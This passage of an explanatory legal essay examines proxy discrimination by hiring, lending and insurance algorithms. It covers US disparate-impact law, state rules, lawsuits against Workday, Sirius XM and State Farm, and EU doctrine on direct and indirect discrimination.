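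In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the matter to courts, according to Swisher. That would matter less than the change in lending, because the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in housing. An agency can stop bringing such cases, but it can't abolish the claims. The Court has never ruled on disparate-impact claims under the credit statute, so borrowers depend more on the CFPB's rule and on the outcome of the October 2026 lawsuit against it.

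### States keep looking at effects

In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded to the federal changes with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They said that disparate-impact law remains enforceable and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute. They also argued that looking at effects helps expose deliberate discrimination that is well disguised. Massachusetts had already brought a disparate-impact case against the lender Earnest over its use of colleges' default rates.

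Some states explicitly mention proxies in their rules. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. This definition covers any characteristic that can stand in for a protected one, however it is used. But employers break the rules only if their use of the system also discriminates, which limits the harm such a broad definition could do.

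An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It separately forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Zip code is the best-known proxy, but a model trained without it can often recover much of the same information from other features.

Colorado's 2021 insurance law comes closer to separating legitimate from illegitimate correlations. It covers outside consumer data, and algorithms that use the data, when they correlate with race or another protected trait and lead to a disproportionately bad result for the group. The insurer is liable only if that result exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with the underlying insurance practice, including losses. An insurer could therefore charge more in a zip code with high claims, but only as much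 more as the claims justify. ProPublica tried to measure almost the same thing in car insurance, whether price differences exceeded what claims justified, and the arguments over its claims data suggest the Colorado standard will be hard to apply.

### Three lawsuits

Derek Mobley, who brought the lawsuit over Workday's screening software, is Black, over forty and disabled. He got none of the jobs he applied for, and some rejections arrived at two in the morning. In 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. In May 2025 it certified a collective action, letting others join. According to Swisher, those claims are still pending.

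In May 2026 the same court refused to make Workday give Mobley the data from its bias tests. It accepted Workday's account that its lawyers had selected the data and that the testing was done to provide legal advice. Mobley may still be able to get the underlying data another way. Law firms have since advised companies to have their lawyers direct bias tests so that the results stay confidential. The ruling makes Fagan's approach harder to use, because plaintiffs who can't see how a model treats each group will struggle to propose a better model.

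Swisher proposes requiring an assessment before anyone uses such a model. Companies would tell a regulator what categories the model creates, how closely those track protected groups, and what is likely to happen to the people in them, including effects that build up over time. For example, a lender that labels someone "subprime" charges them more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay.

The complaint in *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in Michigan in August 2025, is closer to a typical proxy case. Harper alleges that Sirius XM used software from iCIMS to screen and rank applicants by details that correlate with race, including schools, job history and zip codes, and that the software disproportionately excluded Black applicants. He sued under the main employment statute, which allows disparate-impact claims, and under an older civil rights law that covers only intentional discrimination.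 For the second claim, he would have to show that someone meant to exclude Black applicants, which is very hard if an algorithm set the weights.

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, the plaintiffs allege that the algorithms State Farm uses to process insurance claims produced statistically significant racial disparities. In September 2023, a federal court in Illinois let them proceed with a disparate impact claim under one section of the Fair Housing Act. It dismissed their claims under two other sections but allowed them to refile.

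None of the rulings Swisher describes decides whether a particular variable is a proxy. A court may never have to decide this in a disparate-impact case, because the plaintiff can win by showing an unjustified effect, whatever the reason for it.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law divides discrimination in a similar way but sets the boundary in a different place. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A company can defend a neutral rule by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. It can almost never defend direct discrimination, however useful the characteristic is for prediction. For example, the EU's highest court ruled in *Test-Achats* that insurers couldn't use sex to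 set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

Unlike American disparate treatment, direct discrimination doesn't require intent. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that some algorithms discriminate directly even when they contain no protected characteristic and nobody meant any harm. The clearest cases involve a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to the characteristic and significantly influences the decision. Pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex, and marriage is inextricably linked to sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples can't marry. A credit model that rewarded marriage there would discriminate directly.

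British courts ask whether the criterion corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool was free for people who had reached the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay, while women of the same age didn't. Although most men were unaffected, this was direct discrimination because everyone who lost out through the difference in retirement ages was a man.

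The EU court has been somewhat more flexible about how closely a proxy must match a protected trait. In *WABE*, it held that an employer could ban all visible political, philosophical and religious signs without discriminating directly, since anyone may have a religion or belief. But banning only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require head coverings, even though such a ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

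Most of the proxies in American debates would fail these tests. Zip code would have to be challenged as indirect discrimination, because a model that lowers scores for a mostly Black zip code also lowers them for its white residents. Massachusetts's preference for veterans also disadvantaged many men who had never served. The women's colleges are a stronger candidate for direct discrimination, since nearly everyone who loses points for attending one is a woman. Hellman reaches the same conclusion about Wellesley by a different argument.

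A combination of features can also have an exact link to a protected trait when no single feature does. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that starts to admit girls. Once the school has many female graduates, attending it reveals little about a person's sex, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is a man. A machine learning model could easily find a combination like this, though courts haven't decided how complicated a combination they will consider.

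Weerts and colleagues looked for such links in a standard dataset of 48,842 Americans from the 1994 census. Mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though nearly everyone listed as a husband was male and nearly everyone listed as a wife was female. The other categories mix men and women, which lowered the overall figure. Someone who relied on that figure, as Swisher's test does for a model's output, could miss a link that a European court would probably call inextricable.

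Even a perfect association between a proxy and race isn't always enough. All 23 people in the dataset who were born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would treat Laos as inextricably linked to race, because there were too few people and because the EU court has warned against presuming that everyone from a country shares one ethnic origin.

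European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. According to Aarhus University's summary of *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, the philosophers Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue that important cases of algorithmic discrimination belong to a third category, non-direct discrimination. They think this category also explains some cases of unconscious bias. It might help with a variable like zip code, which is more closely tied to race than most neutral criteria but doesn't pick out only one group. Courts would still need to decide how strong a justification to require for using such a variable.

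### Using sensitive data to find bias in the EU

To test whether a proxy leads to discrimination by ethnicity or religion, European companies need to know people's ethnicity or religion, but EU data protection law generally forbids them from processing that information. Sex isn't on the list of specially protected data, so sex discrimination is easier to test for.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. A provider could use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't work. It had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it had corrected the bias. The exception didn't require people to reveal their ethnicity, so a company might still have no reliable record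 of it to test with.
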